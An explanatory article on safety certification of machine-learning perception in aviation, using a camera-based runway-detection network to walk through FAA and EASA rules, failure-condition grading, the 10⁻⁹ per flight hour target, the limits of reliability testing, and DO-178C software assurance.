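# Safety certification of machine-learning perception in aviation and other high-assurance fields

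## How aircraft systems are approved and what a learned perception component does

In safety certification, an aviation authority determines whether an aircraft design, including all its equipment, meets the safety rules. Machine-learning perception is new to this process. A perception component turns sensor data, such as camera images, into information about the world, such as the position of a runway. In a learned component, a neural network does this, and engineers train it on example data instead of writing out instructions for it. Makers of cars, trains and nuclear plants face similar questions under their own standards.

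In a vision-based landing system for an airliner, a forward-facing camera films the approach, a neural network finds the runway in each image, and ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's location and shape in the image. Crews today land with help from GPS and the instrument landing system, which uses radio beams from transmitters beside the runway. A camera could supplement these aids or perhaps replace them. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) treats runway detection as the basis for calculating the aircraft's position, so a detection error can carry through to the landing guidance.

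### The rule and the accepted ways of meeting it

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the design rules for civil aircraft and approves each new type. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same in Europe. The American rules for airliners are in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and EASA's counterpart is CS-25. Where the two differ, a manufacturer that wants approval from both agencies must satisfy both texts or obtain an exemption or a finding of equivalent safety. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA revision of part 25 in force since 26 September 2024, brought the two closer together.

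The central rule for the runway camera is section 25.1309, which covers equipment and systems in general. It requires equipment that matters to safety to perform as intended in the conditions in which the aeroplane operates. The more severe the effect of a failure, the less likely that failure must be, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. The section does not mention cameras or neural networks, and it does not prescribe how to prove compliance.

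The methods for showing that a design meets a rule come from a second layer of documents, which do not have the force of law. In these, an authority publishes accepted means of compliance, which are methods it has agreed in advance to recognise. For section 25.1309, the accepted means is in an FAA advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Its use is voluntary, and the FAA undertakes to consider other methods that an applicant proposes. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) also allows alternatives for software, provided they give an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves them. A manufacturer with a neural network therefore may not need a new law, but it does need a method of proof that the authority will accept, and agreeing on one is much of the difficulty.

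Industry bodies write most of the detailed methods. RTCA, a not-for-profit American association founded in 1935 as the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, is where companies and aviation authorities agree on technical standards. EUROCAE, a non-profit association founded in 1963, brings together manufacturers, operators and regulators in Europe. The two often publish equivalent documents under different numbers. For example, RTCA's DO-178C is EUROCAE's ED-12C. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, issues the recommended practices for whole aircraft and systems. These documents apply to the runway camera as follows.

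| Stage | Document (European equivalent) | Matter to settle for the runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 14 CFR 25.1309 (CS 25.1309) | How unlikely each harmful outcome must be |
| Safety assessment | ARP4761A (ED-135) | What can go wrong on an approach, how badly, and from what causes |
| System development | ARP4754B (ED-79B) | What the camera, computer and displays must do together |
| Software | DO-178C (ED-12C) | Whether the code does what its requirements describe |
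| Electronic hardware | DO-254 (ED-80) | Whether the chips and circuits do so |

### Grading what can go wrong

Safety engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, and grade how severe the result would be. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway SNCF and others, places this step before any decision about architecture. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the whole safety assessment.

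The FAA distinguishes between errors, failures and failure conditions. An error is a mistake by a crew member, a mechanic or a designer. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended. Errors may cause failures but do not count as failures themselves. A failure condition is a resulting state of the aircraft that affects the aircraft or people, taking into account the phase of flight and the weather. Failure conditions that matter to safety fall into four grades of severity.

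| Severity | Effect on the aircraft and crew | Effect on other people | Highest permitted likelihood | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Some discomfort | Probable: may happen in the life of each aircraft | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work | Distress, possibly injuries | Remote: may happen several times across a number of aircraft of the type | C |
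| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too burdened to rely on | Serious or fatal injury to a few | Extremely remote: may happen a few times across all aircraft of the type | B |
| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aircraft | Two or more deaths | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | A |

The FAA also assigns numerical probabilities to these terms, down to the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition. A failure condition with no safety effect has no probability requirement and corresponds to level E.

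The same wrong output from the runway camera could belong in almost any row, depending on what the aircraft does with it. If the system only draws an outline of the runway on a display, in clear weather, while the pilots fly by other means, losing the outline gives the crew slightly more to do. If the autopilot follows the camera down to touchdown in poor visibility with nothing to check it against, a sideways error of a few tens of metres could put the wheels off the runway. The severity also depends on whether the crew can tell that something is wrong, because a plausible but false runway gives them no reason to break off the approach, as a blank display would.

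Pai (2025) makes a similar judgement in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* about a camera system that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the crew near a restricted area. Loss and malfunction of the alert both count as minor, because the pilots are already looking out for the signs and the alert is an extra layer of protection. Advisory uses like this are an easier place to start with learned perception than automatic landing, even where the network is much the same.

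### Tracing causes

After grading a failure condition, engineers trace its possible causes, commonly with a fault tree. This diagram puts the unwanted event at the top, with its causes branching out below, joined by logical gates. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur together. If the causes are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate and, when small, roughly add at an OR gate.

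For the runway camera, the top event could be "autopilot follows a false position to the ground". This happens only if the camera channel gives a false position and a cross-check against GPS fails to catch it. If, for illustration, the camera channel gave a false position on one approach in 10,000 and the cross-check missed one such error in 1,000, the top event would occur on one approach in ten million. Below the camera channel is an OR gate, because any one of several faults could produce the false position, including a damaged lens, a faulty processor or a wrong answer from the network.

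Multiplying the probabilities of the two causes is valid only if the causes are independent. If the camera software and the GPS check use the same faulty runway coordinates, that one error makes both fail. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and a single failure must not cause a catastrophe.

Failures can also be random or systematic. Random failures come from wear or chance damage, as when a camera sensor gives out after years of vibration, and engineers can estimate how often they happen from the record of similar parts. A wrong sign in the code that converts the runway's place in the image into a position causes a systematic failure. Every aircraft with that code has the defect, and the failure recurs whenever the same conditions trigger it. Adding a second identical computer with its own camera helps against a worn-out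 sensor but not against the wrong sign, because both computers make the same mistake at the same moment.

Fault trees for conventional aircraft treat hardware and software differently. According to Pai, engineers divide the numerical safety target among hardware items and check that the hardware meets its share, while for software they rely on a disciplined search for development errors.

### From the system to its software and hardware

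SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the stage of development between the whole aircraft and its individual parts. Engineers assign each function to a system, write requirements for the system and divide them between its software and hardware. They check that these are the right requirements (validation) and later that the finished design meets them (verification). For the runway camera, one requirement might set a maximum position error at a given distance from touchdown, and another might require the system to withdraw its guidance within a second of losing track of the runway. The FAA recognised the previous edition, ARP4754A, in its 2011 circular *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, and its 2024 circular directs applicants to the latest version.

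At this stage each function and item also receives a development assurance level (DAL), from A to E, which sets how rigorously the developer must work based on the harm a failure could do. The table above shows the usual level for each severity, but the architecture can change it. For example, an independent backup may justify a lower level for one of the parts.

Effort is graded in this way because not every system can be tested exhaustively. Engineers can find design errors in a simple device by testing every case or inspecting it directly. For a system with complex functions, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would require too many tests. Developers then rely on development assurance, which comprises all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that they have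 found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

Software is then developed under DO-178C, which sets objectives for planning, development and verification according to the level. The FAA recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Electronic hardware is developed under DO-254, which the agency recognises for levels A to C in *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022). Under this guidance, a custom chip counts as simple only if tests and analyses together can ensure that it performs correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions. A chip designed to run a large neural network would hardly qualify, so its maker would have to follow the fuller process for complex devices.

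### What the trained network does

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. For a task like runway detection, developers usually set the parameters by supervised learning. They collect images of approaches and label each one with the correct answer, such as the pixel positions of the runway's corners. For an image x with label u, a network with parameters θ produces the output h(x; θ), and a loss function measures how far that output is from u. An optimisation program then adjusts θ in small steps, over many passes through the images, to reduce the average loss.

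After training, developers test the network on labelled images that they kept out of the training set. They want it to generalise, which means giving the right answers for runways and lighting that the training images did not contain. It will rarely do so perfectly. Delseny and colleagues identify three sources of error inherent in the method. The chosen family of functions may not include the ideal one, the training images are only a sample of all possible images, and the optimisation may not find the best available parameters.

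When the results are good enough, the developers freeze the network's parameters and load them onto the aircraft's computer. In flight, the computer runs the network without changing it. Software prepares each camera image, for example by resizing it, passes it through the network, and filters the results. Pai's sign detector, for instance, confirms a sign only when enough of twelve successive images contain a detection. A machine-learning constituent is the trained model or models together with this supporting data processing, treated as one unit for assurance.

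The network can be wrong in several ways. It can miss a runway that is in the image (a false negative) or detect one that is not there (a false positive), for example by marking a taxiway or a straight road as a runway. It can also find the right runway but place its corners inaccurately, which can matter just as much for landing guidance. Missing a runway at a great distance may only delay the guidance, while a false detection close to the ground may make it wrong.

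How often such mistakes occur depends on the conditions, so developers define an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the runway camera, the ODD might specify paved runways at listed airports, daylight, a minimum visibility, and a range of distances and approach angles. Good results within the ODD give no assurance that the network will work outside it, such as at night or over snow.

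Freezing the network also matters for approval. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which stays static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and calls for distinct assurance methods. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the agency's view that a learned system can be assured as part of system design and validation. A system that keeps learning may come to differ from the version that the authority examined. The FAA warns that it "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Delseny and colleagues limit their analysis to supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, as a reasonable first step towards certification.

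Like ordinary software, a frozen network always produces the same output for an identical input, as Pai explains. Its errors are therefore systematic, meaning that a wrong answer will recur whenever the same input does. The errors may still look random to an observer, because the camera hardly ever records exactly the same image twice, and their frequency depends on the images, which vary with the weather, the light and the airport.

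In conventional software, a programmer can point to the requirement behind a line of code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that a runway-finding network's behaviour comes from data and that no engineer specified it. Regulators have begun to respond. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is moving toward requirements for AI in particular domains of aviation.

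An authority accepts software because it was developed rigorously, without requiring a measured failure rate. The software assurance analogy is the argument that an authority can accept a learned component on the same basis. This argument depends on whether evidence about the data, the training and the finished model can justify as much confidence as requirements, reviews and tests justify in ordinary code.

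## The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and why testing cannot show it is met

Authorities accept aircraft software without a measured failure rate largely because nobody can measure a rate as low as the most critical functions would need. The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one occurrence in a billion hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

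### Where the number comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, as the FAA recounts in an appendix to its 2024 circular *System Design and Analysis*. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority put the probability of a severe accident at about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. It roughly estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, so systems as a whole should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Analysing every hazard to prove this was onerous and somewhat impractical. The authority instead assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions due to its systems, and gave each an equal share:

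10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The result is approximate, because the tenth was a rough estimate and the hundred was an assumption. The FAA adopted the scheme in a 1982 circular and has kept the values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It states that the values are not accident-rate goals. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough by itself if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

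The limits for the other grades of severity differ by successive factors of 100. The last column of the table below gives the expected number of occurrences in 100 million flight hours for one failure condition exactly at its limit.

| Severity | Highest average probability per flight hour | Expected occurrences in 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 100,000 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 |
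| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 |

The FAA does not require a calculation for minor failure conditions. For the others, it treats the limits as orders of magnitude and may accept a result up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions and up to twice the limit for major ones.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about nine hours a day, would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that a system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 0.1 chance of failing at least once in such a fleet over that time. They find the requirement reasonable because an aircraft is likely to have many such critical systems. If each of the hundred assumed failure conditions occurred at exactly this rate, the fleet could expect about ten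 catastrophes.

### A target for the failure condition, not for its parts

The 10⁻⁹ target applies to a failure condition, such as "autopilot follows a false position to the ground". No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so a design normally meets the target by ensuring that only a combination of failures can cause one. Each failure in the combination is far more likely than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

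The FAA's circular includes a worked fault tree for a 2.5-hour flight, in which seven combinations of failures lead to the same catastrophe. The parts have failure rates between 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. In one combination, a part fails while another is already broken. The first part has a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight, and the second has a 10⁻⁵ probability of being broken, so the combination has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. The seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is within the limit. The design still does not comply, partly because one failure can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, and the FAA limits hidden failures separately.

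Some writing on AI applies the 10⁻⁹ target to a part or a function instead. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, apply it to each key component of an aircraft. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI by statistics, presents it as a limit under DO-178 for functions such as flight control. Under the FAA's scheme, a runway-detecting network does not have to reach 10⁻⁹ by itself. If its failure alone would be catastrophic, even reaching 10⁻⁹ would not be enough, because the scheme does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic.

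The 10⁻⁹ calculation excludes software errors, because the FAA applies numerical probabilities only to contributors that are "statistically controllable" and relies on development assurance to address errors. Littlewood and Strigini object that if 10⁻⁹ came from a real risk analysis, it would have to cover every cause of the catastrophe, including design faults.

The omission can also mislead engineers about where the risk lies. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) illustrates this with a small fault tree, in which a system fails if a software element and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part 10⁻⁵. It is common to enter an implausibly low figure for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, and the third part then accounts for practically all the risk. If the evidence justified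 only 10⁻² for the software, the software and its backup would together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as the third part. Engineers who worked on the third part first would then be addressing the smaller risk.

### From failures per hour to failures per input

Putting a real number there would require measuring the software's failure rate. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, worked out what this would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They first address the objection that software does not wear out, so a program is either correct or incorrect and has no failure rate. They answer that a program receives a changing stream of inputs from its environment, gives a right or wrong answer to each, and produces the wrong answers at irregular intervals. A frozen neural network behaves in the same way.

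Suppose that each input has the same small probability p of producing a failure, and that the program handles K inputs an hour. Over t hours it handles Kt inputs, and the probability P of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ

Solving for p, with an approximation that is very accurate when p is small, gives the failure rate per input that a requirement on the whole flight implies:

p = −ln(1 − P) / (Kt) ≈ P / (Kt)

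A digital flight-control system typically handles at least ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. If the probability of failure over the whole flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹, then p, the probability of a wrong answer on each input, must not exceed 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one in 360 trillion. This is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit, which allows 10⁻⁹ for each hour of the flight and therefore one wrong answer in 36 trillion inputs.

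The formula assumes that p stays constant. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which reviews statistical models for self-driving cars, warns that this assumption and the related assumption that events are independent may not hold when the software is updated or the surroundings change. Butler and Finelli expected a varying p to require even more testing, since testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in the flight.

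### How long the test would last

The traditional way to measure reliability is to run identical units under realistic conditions and wait for failures. If the mean time to failure is μ, and testers replace each failed unit, the expected time until n units have produced r failures is μr/n. A probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so one unit would take about 1.14 million years to produce its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years. Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten units.

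A single failure is also weak evidence. They consider a test to tell a system that meets the requirement from one that is ten times worse, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. They calculate that the testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 units under test.

A test can also require zero failures. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the probability of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives T = ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ. After that many failure-free hours, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, because a worse system would have less than a 5% chance of passing. The table applies this to the FAA's limits.

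| Failure rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Direct testing is therefore realistic for the first two rows. Before an aircraft enters service, most developers cannot do enough testing for the third row, and no one can for the fourth. If one failure occurs during the test and the testers leave the program unchanged, the required test time rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. If they repair the program, they must test it again as a new program.

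### Whether repairs can shorten the test

Developers repair programs during testing, and a reliability-growth model is a statistical model that uses the record of past failures and repairs to estimate the reliability of the latest version. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six programs from an earlier NASA experiment. In the first program, the measured failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six steps of debugging. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it, which gave a predicted probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ after the removal of 23 bugs. The remaining bugs would by then cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 10¹⁴ test cases, or 340,000 years at a tenth of a second each. Across the six programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend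 continued.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same slowing down in records from a command-and-control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time, and total testing time was 22 times that. After 130 failures, the mean had risen to 1,054, but total testing time was 70 times the mean. This is probably because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving the rare ones. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

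Most reliability growth models also assume that each repair works, or average out the occasional setback. In a critical system, a repair could introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and testing can rule that out only if the new version runs for a long time without a failure. The models do predict well for programs of ordinary reliability, once there is enough failure data to check which model fits.

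### Whether several versions can be multiplied together

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by running several units in parallel, since physically separate units with their own power supplies seldom fail at the same time. The software counterpart is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voting mechanism picks the majority answer.

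If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input a second, this comes to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and testers could check each version with a few million inputs. But this improvement over a single version depends entirely on the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli calculate that without it, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

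Testing whether the versions fail independently would also take too long. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. If they were independent, they would fail together only about once in ten billion hours, so the actual rate of joint failure is roughly a thousand times higher than the assumption predicts. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

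Where failures are common enough to count, experiments have found that separately written versions of a program tend to fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same missile-launch decision program, and ran all the versions on a million random inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini explain that if one version fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so a second version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never met.

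In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They used five coding agents with 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of these failures traced back to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds that earlier research on AI-written code measured correctness, quality and diversity, none of which shows whether programs fail independently.

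Voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while groups of three with a majority vote failed on an average of 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about three, instead of the several hundred expected under independence. That improvement is worthwhile, but it does not support multiplying the failure rates of two similar neural networks, which might both fail on the same foggy image.

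### What other evidence can add

An authority never judges a system on test hours alone. It also knows who built the system, what methods they used and what their earlier results were. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to examine how much this knowledge can add. An observer starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and revises it using the test results.

They first take an observer with no prior knowledge who sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for a further t hours is then

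R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For an observer who knows only that a program has run without failure for a certain time, there is an even chance that it will run for that long again before failing. The observer would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to expect a median of a billion hours until the next failure.

In the simplest version of their model, an observer's prior belief counts as b failure-free hours already seen. After a further t₀ hours of testing without failure, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀. A developer who can test for 1,000 hours and wants a median of a million must therefore start with a prior belief equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours. The test contributes only a thousandth of the result, so the confidence comes almost entirely from whatever justified the prior belief.

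The usual justification is that the developer followed a method that has worked before. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of n earlier projects, and there is no other information, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next system will fall short. Even this is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the projects are alike. Nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects, and Littlewood and Strigini ask whether experience of building an automatic landing system would count towards a fly-by-wire system. Mathematical proof of a program avoids the statistical problem, but the proof may contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining several kinds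 of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini judge that it does not give enough to reach ultra-high levels.

A later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), suggests a different reading of what good practice achieves. Careful specification, review and proof aim to remove every fault, so they are evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that the program will never fail. They do not directly support any particular failure rate above zero. This can be a strong argument for a short, simple program. It is much harder to make for a neural network that reads images, because its developers usually know from their own tests that it makes some mistakes.

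### Where measurement works

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in service, because testers can run those inputs much faster than they would normally arrive. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second in service needs 1.14 million years of testing to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. One that receives an input once an hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input once a month needs 16 days. The exception could apply to an emergency function that acts only on rare demands, but not to a flight-control computer, because its input rate is fixed. In practice, systems that receive inputs less often tend to do more computing per input, and someone must check that each answer is right, so real tests would take longer than these figures.

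Ashmore argues more broadly for measuring what can be measured. By the same reasoning as for failure-free hours, 4.61 million tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in a million per demand with 99% confidence, and many small embedded programs can easily run that many tests. In one trial, his laboratory ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core. If a program takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, it has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core computer running at that speed can try them all in a day. He argues that even a figure accurate only to within a factor of ten would help engineers decide which part of a system to improve. He accepts that continuously running software is harder to test, since it would need 4.61 million failure-free hours instead of 4.61 million tests.

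Faster computers have not removed the problem. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that developers could now simulate very long periods of operation cheaply, but this leaves doubts about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the test oracle, the program that judges each answer, can be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Practitioners still argue about what testing can show. In *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) disputed another member's claim that the 1993 paper rules out statistical evidence for all but the lowest grade of safety function.

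### Camera frames and test images

A network that processes ten images a second from a landing camera is in the same position as Butler and Finelli's flight-control program. Over a three-minute approach it processes 1,800 images, and a false position near the ground would be catastrophic. For a failure condition that matters in only one phase of flight, the FAA applies the limit per flight and does not let the applicant spread the risk over the hours of cruising, so the limit is 10⁻⁹ per landing. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, an unsigned critique, calls this a misunderstanding and a departure from EASA's method, which divides the probability by the average length of a flight. For ten-hour flights, EASA's method would allow 10⁻⁸ per landing.

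If an error on a single image were enough to cause the catastrophe, the FAA's limit would allow one error in 1.8 trillion images. Showing with 95% confidence that a network meets this limit would take three billion approaches without an error. No sensible design would depend on a single image. Software can compare successive images and check the result against other sensors, and Pai uses this to derive a higher allowable error rate per image. The calculation still shows that a test set alone cannot establish that the limit is met. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test images, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below 3 in 10,000.

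Images from the same approach are also strongly correlated. If low sun hides the runway in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. The 1,800 images may then provide little more evidence than one trial, so the number of approaches in a test set can matter more than the number of images.

Goldman and Tsotsos raise a further objection, that test images are seldom a random sample of what the camera will meet. People choose them because they are available, and search engines and sunny days supply more of some kinds than others. Suppose there are N possible images and testers use n of them. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is

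E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

where σ² is the variance of the network's accuracy from image to image, and ρ is the correlation between an image's being in the test set and the network's getting it right. In a random sample, E[ρ²] is 1/(N − 1), which cancels the N − 1 in the formula. The error then shrinks as n grows, and the size of the population hardly matters. If testers tend to collect easy images, ρ does not shrink in this way, and the enormous N multiplies the error. With a correlation of only 0.1, a test on half of all possible images would be no more accurate than a random sample of 100.

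As evidence that such a correlation exists, Goldman and Tsotsos cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had assembled these by the same process as the originals. Testers cannot calculate ρ from the test set itself, so they need outside knowledge to correct for it. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that developers will never have enough images, and recommend examining how a network reaches its decisions instead of relying on its test accuracy.

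Their conclusion is too strong when testers can sample the operation itself. They accept this for medical scans, where all the X-rays a hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, provided the next year is similar. The same might be true of a runway camera with a narrow operational design domain. An airline could record every approach to the listed airports for a year while crews landed by other means, and compare the network's outputs with the aircraft's true position. The results would not extend to a new airport, and the rarest weather might not occur during that year.

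On those terms, testing can support modest claims. Showing that the camera channel gives a false position on no more than one approach in 10,000 takes 30,000 approaches without such an error, which a fleet of 100 aircraft each landing four times a day would fly in 75 days. Showing that the GPS cross-check misses no more than one such error in 1,000 takes another 3,000 trials. If the two failures are independent, the combined rate is one in ten million approaches, still a hundred times too high for a catastrophic failure condition. Measuring that combined rate directly would take the same fleet about 205 years, so the argument for independence has to come from the design.

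## How DO-178C assures software without giving it a failure rate

When testing cannot establish that the failure rate is low enough, the authority relies on a record of how the developer specified, wrote and checked the software. DO-178C sets out what that record must show.

DO-178C, written by an RTCA and EUROCAE committee, states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate, and that safety engineers cannot enter the level in a fault tree as they would a hardware part's failure rate. It also gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability, because the committee had no confidence in their results.

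Rapita Systems, a supplier of software-testing tools, publishes a table of the levels with a "Failure rate" column that lists 10⁻⁹ for level A. That number is the limit for the failure condition, though readers can easily mistake it for a limit on the software's own failure rate.

The number of objectives the developer must satisfy rises with the level. The counts in the second column below come from Rapita Systems.

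| Level | Objectives | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | None |
| D | 26 | High-level requirements, tests against them, configuration control, quality assurance |
| C | 62 | Low-level requirements, reviews of design and source code, tests that run every statement |
| B | 69 | Tests that take every decision both ways, more checks by someone other than the author |
| A | 71 | Tests of each condition within a decision, checks on machine code that the compiler adds, still more independence |

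The FAA expects a developer who uses DO-178C to satisfy every objective for the assigned level. DO-178C describes activities for meeting these objectives, but the developer may propose different activities.

### From plans to tested code

The developer first writes plans for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The certification plan describes how the developer intends to comply, and the authority agrees to that method by approving the plan.

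The developer then writes high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do. From level C upwards, the developer also writes low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Suppose the runway camera system must withdraw its guidance within a second of losing track of the runway. A high-level requirement might be to mark the guidance invalid after 0.8 seconds without a usable runway position, which leaves 0.2 seconds for the display to react. At ten images a second, the low-level requirement could be a counter that goes up by one for each image without a usable position and returns to zero after a usable one. When the counter reaches eight, the software marks the guidance invalid.

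Some requirements, called derived requirements, come from a design choice and do not trace to any system requirement. For example, the designer might decide to keep showing the last known position while the counter runs. At an approach speed of 70 metres a second, the aircraft could travel 56 metres in that time. The developer must pass this requirement to the engineers doing the system safety assessment, so that they can judge whether it creates a hazard.

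Reviewers compare each layer with the one above it: high-level requirements with system requirements, low-level with high-level, and source code with low-level. At level B, someone other than the author must make many of these comparisons. The FAA also needs to check that the developer has done all this, which takes a lot of work. According to Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, company engineers approved by the FAA do much of this checking, with formal reviews at set stages. Rushby acknowledges that this may look like a conflict of interest, but notes that these engineers can know the system better than an outsider would.

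Testers derive their tests from the requirements and run them on the compiled program, partly because a compiler can introduce errors. Normal tests for the counter would include seven, eight and nine images without a position. Robustness tests would include abnormal inputs, such as images that arrive late or out of order. If the requirements do not specify how to handle these inputs, the tester cannot tell whether the program's output is correct. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for its engineers, explains that robustness tests can expose inadequate requirements, which the developer should then correct.

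Trace records link each requirement to its code and its tests. Engineers follow the links downwards to find requirements that have no code or no test, and upwards to find code that has no requirement. The developer has to account for this extraneous code.

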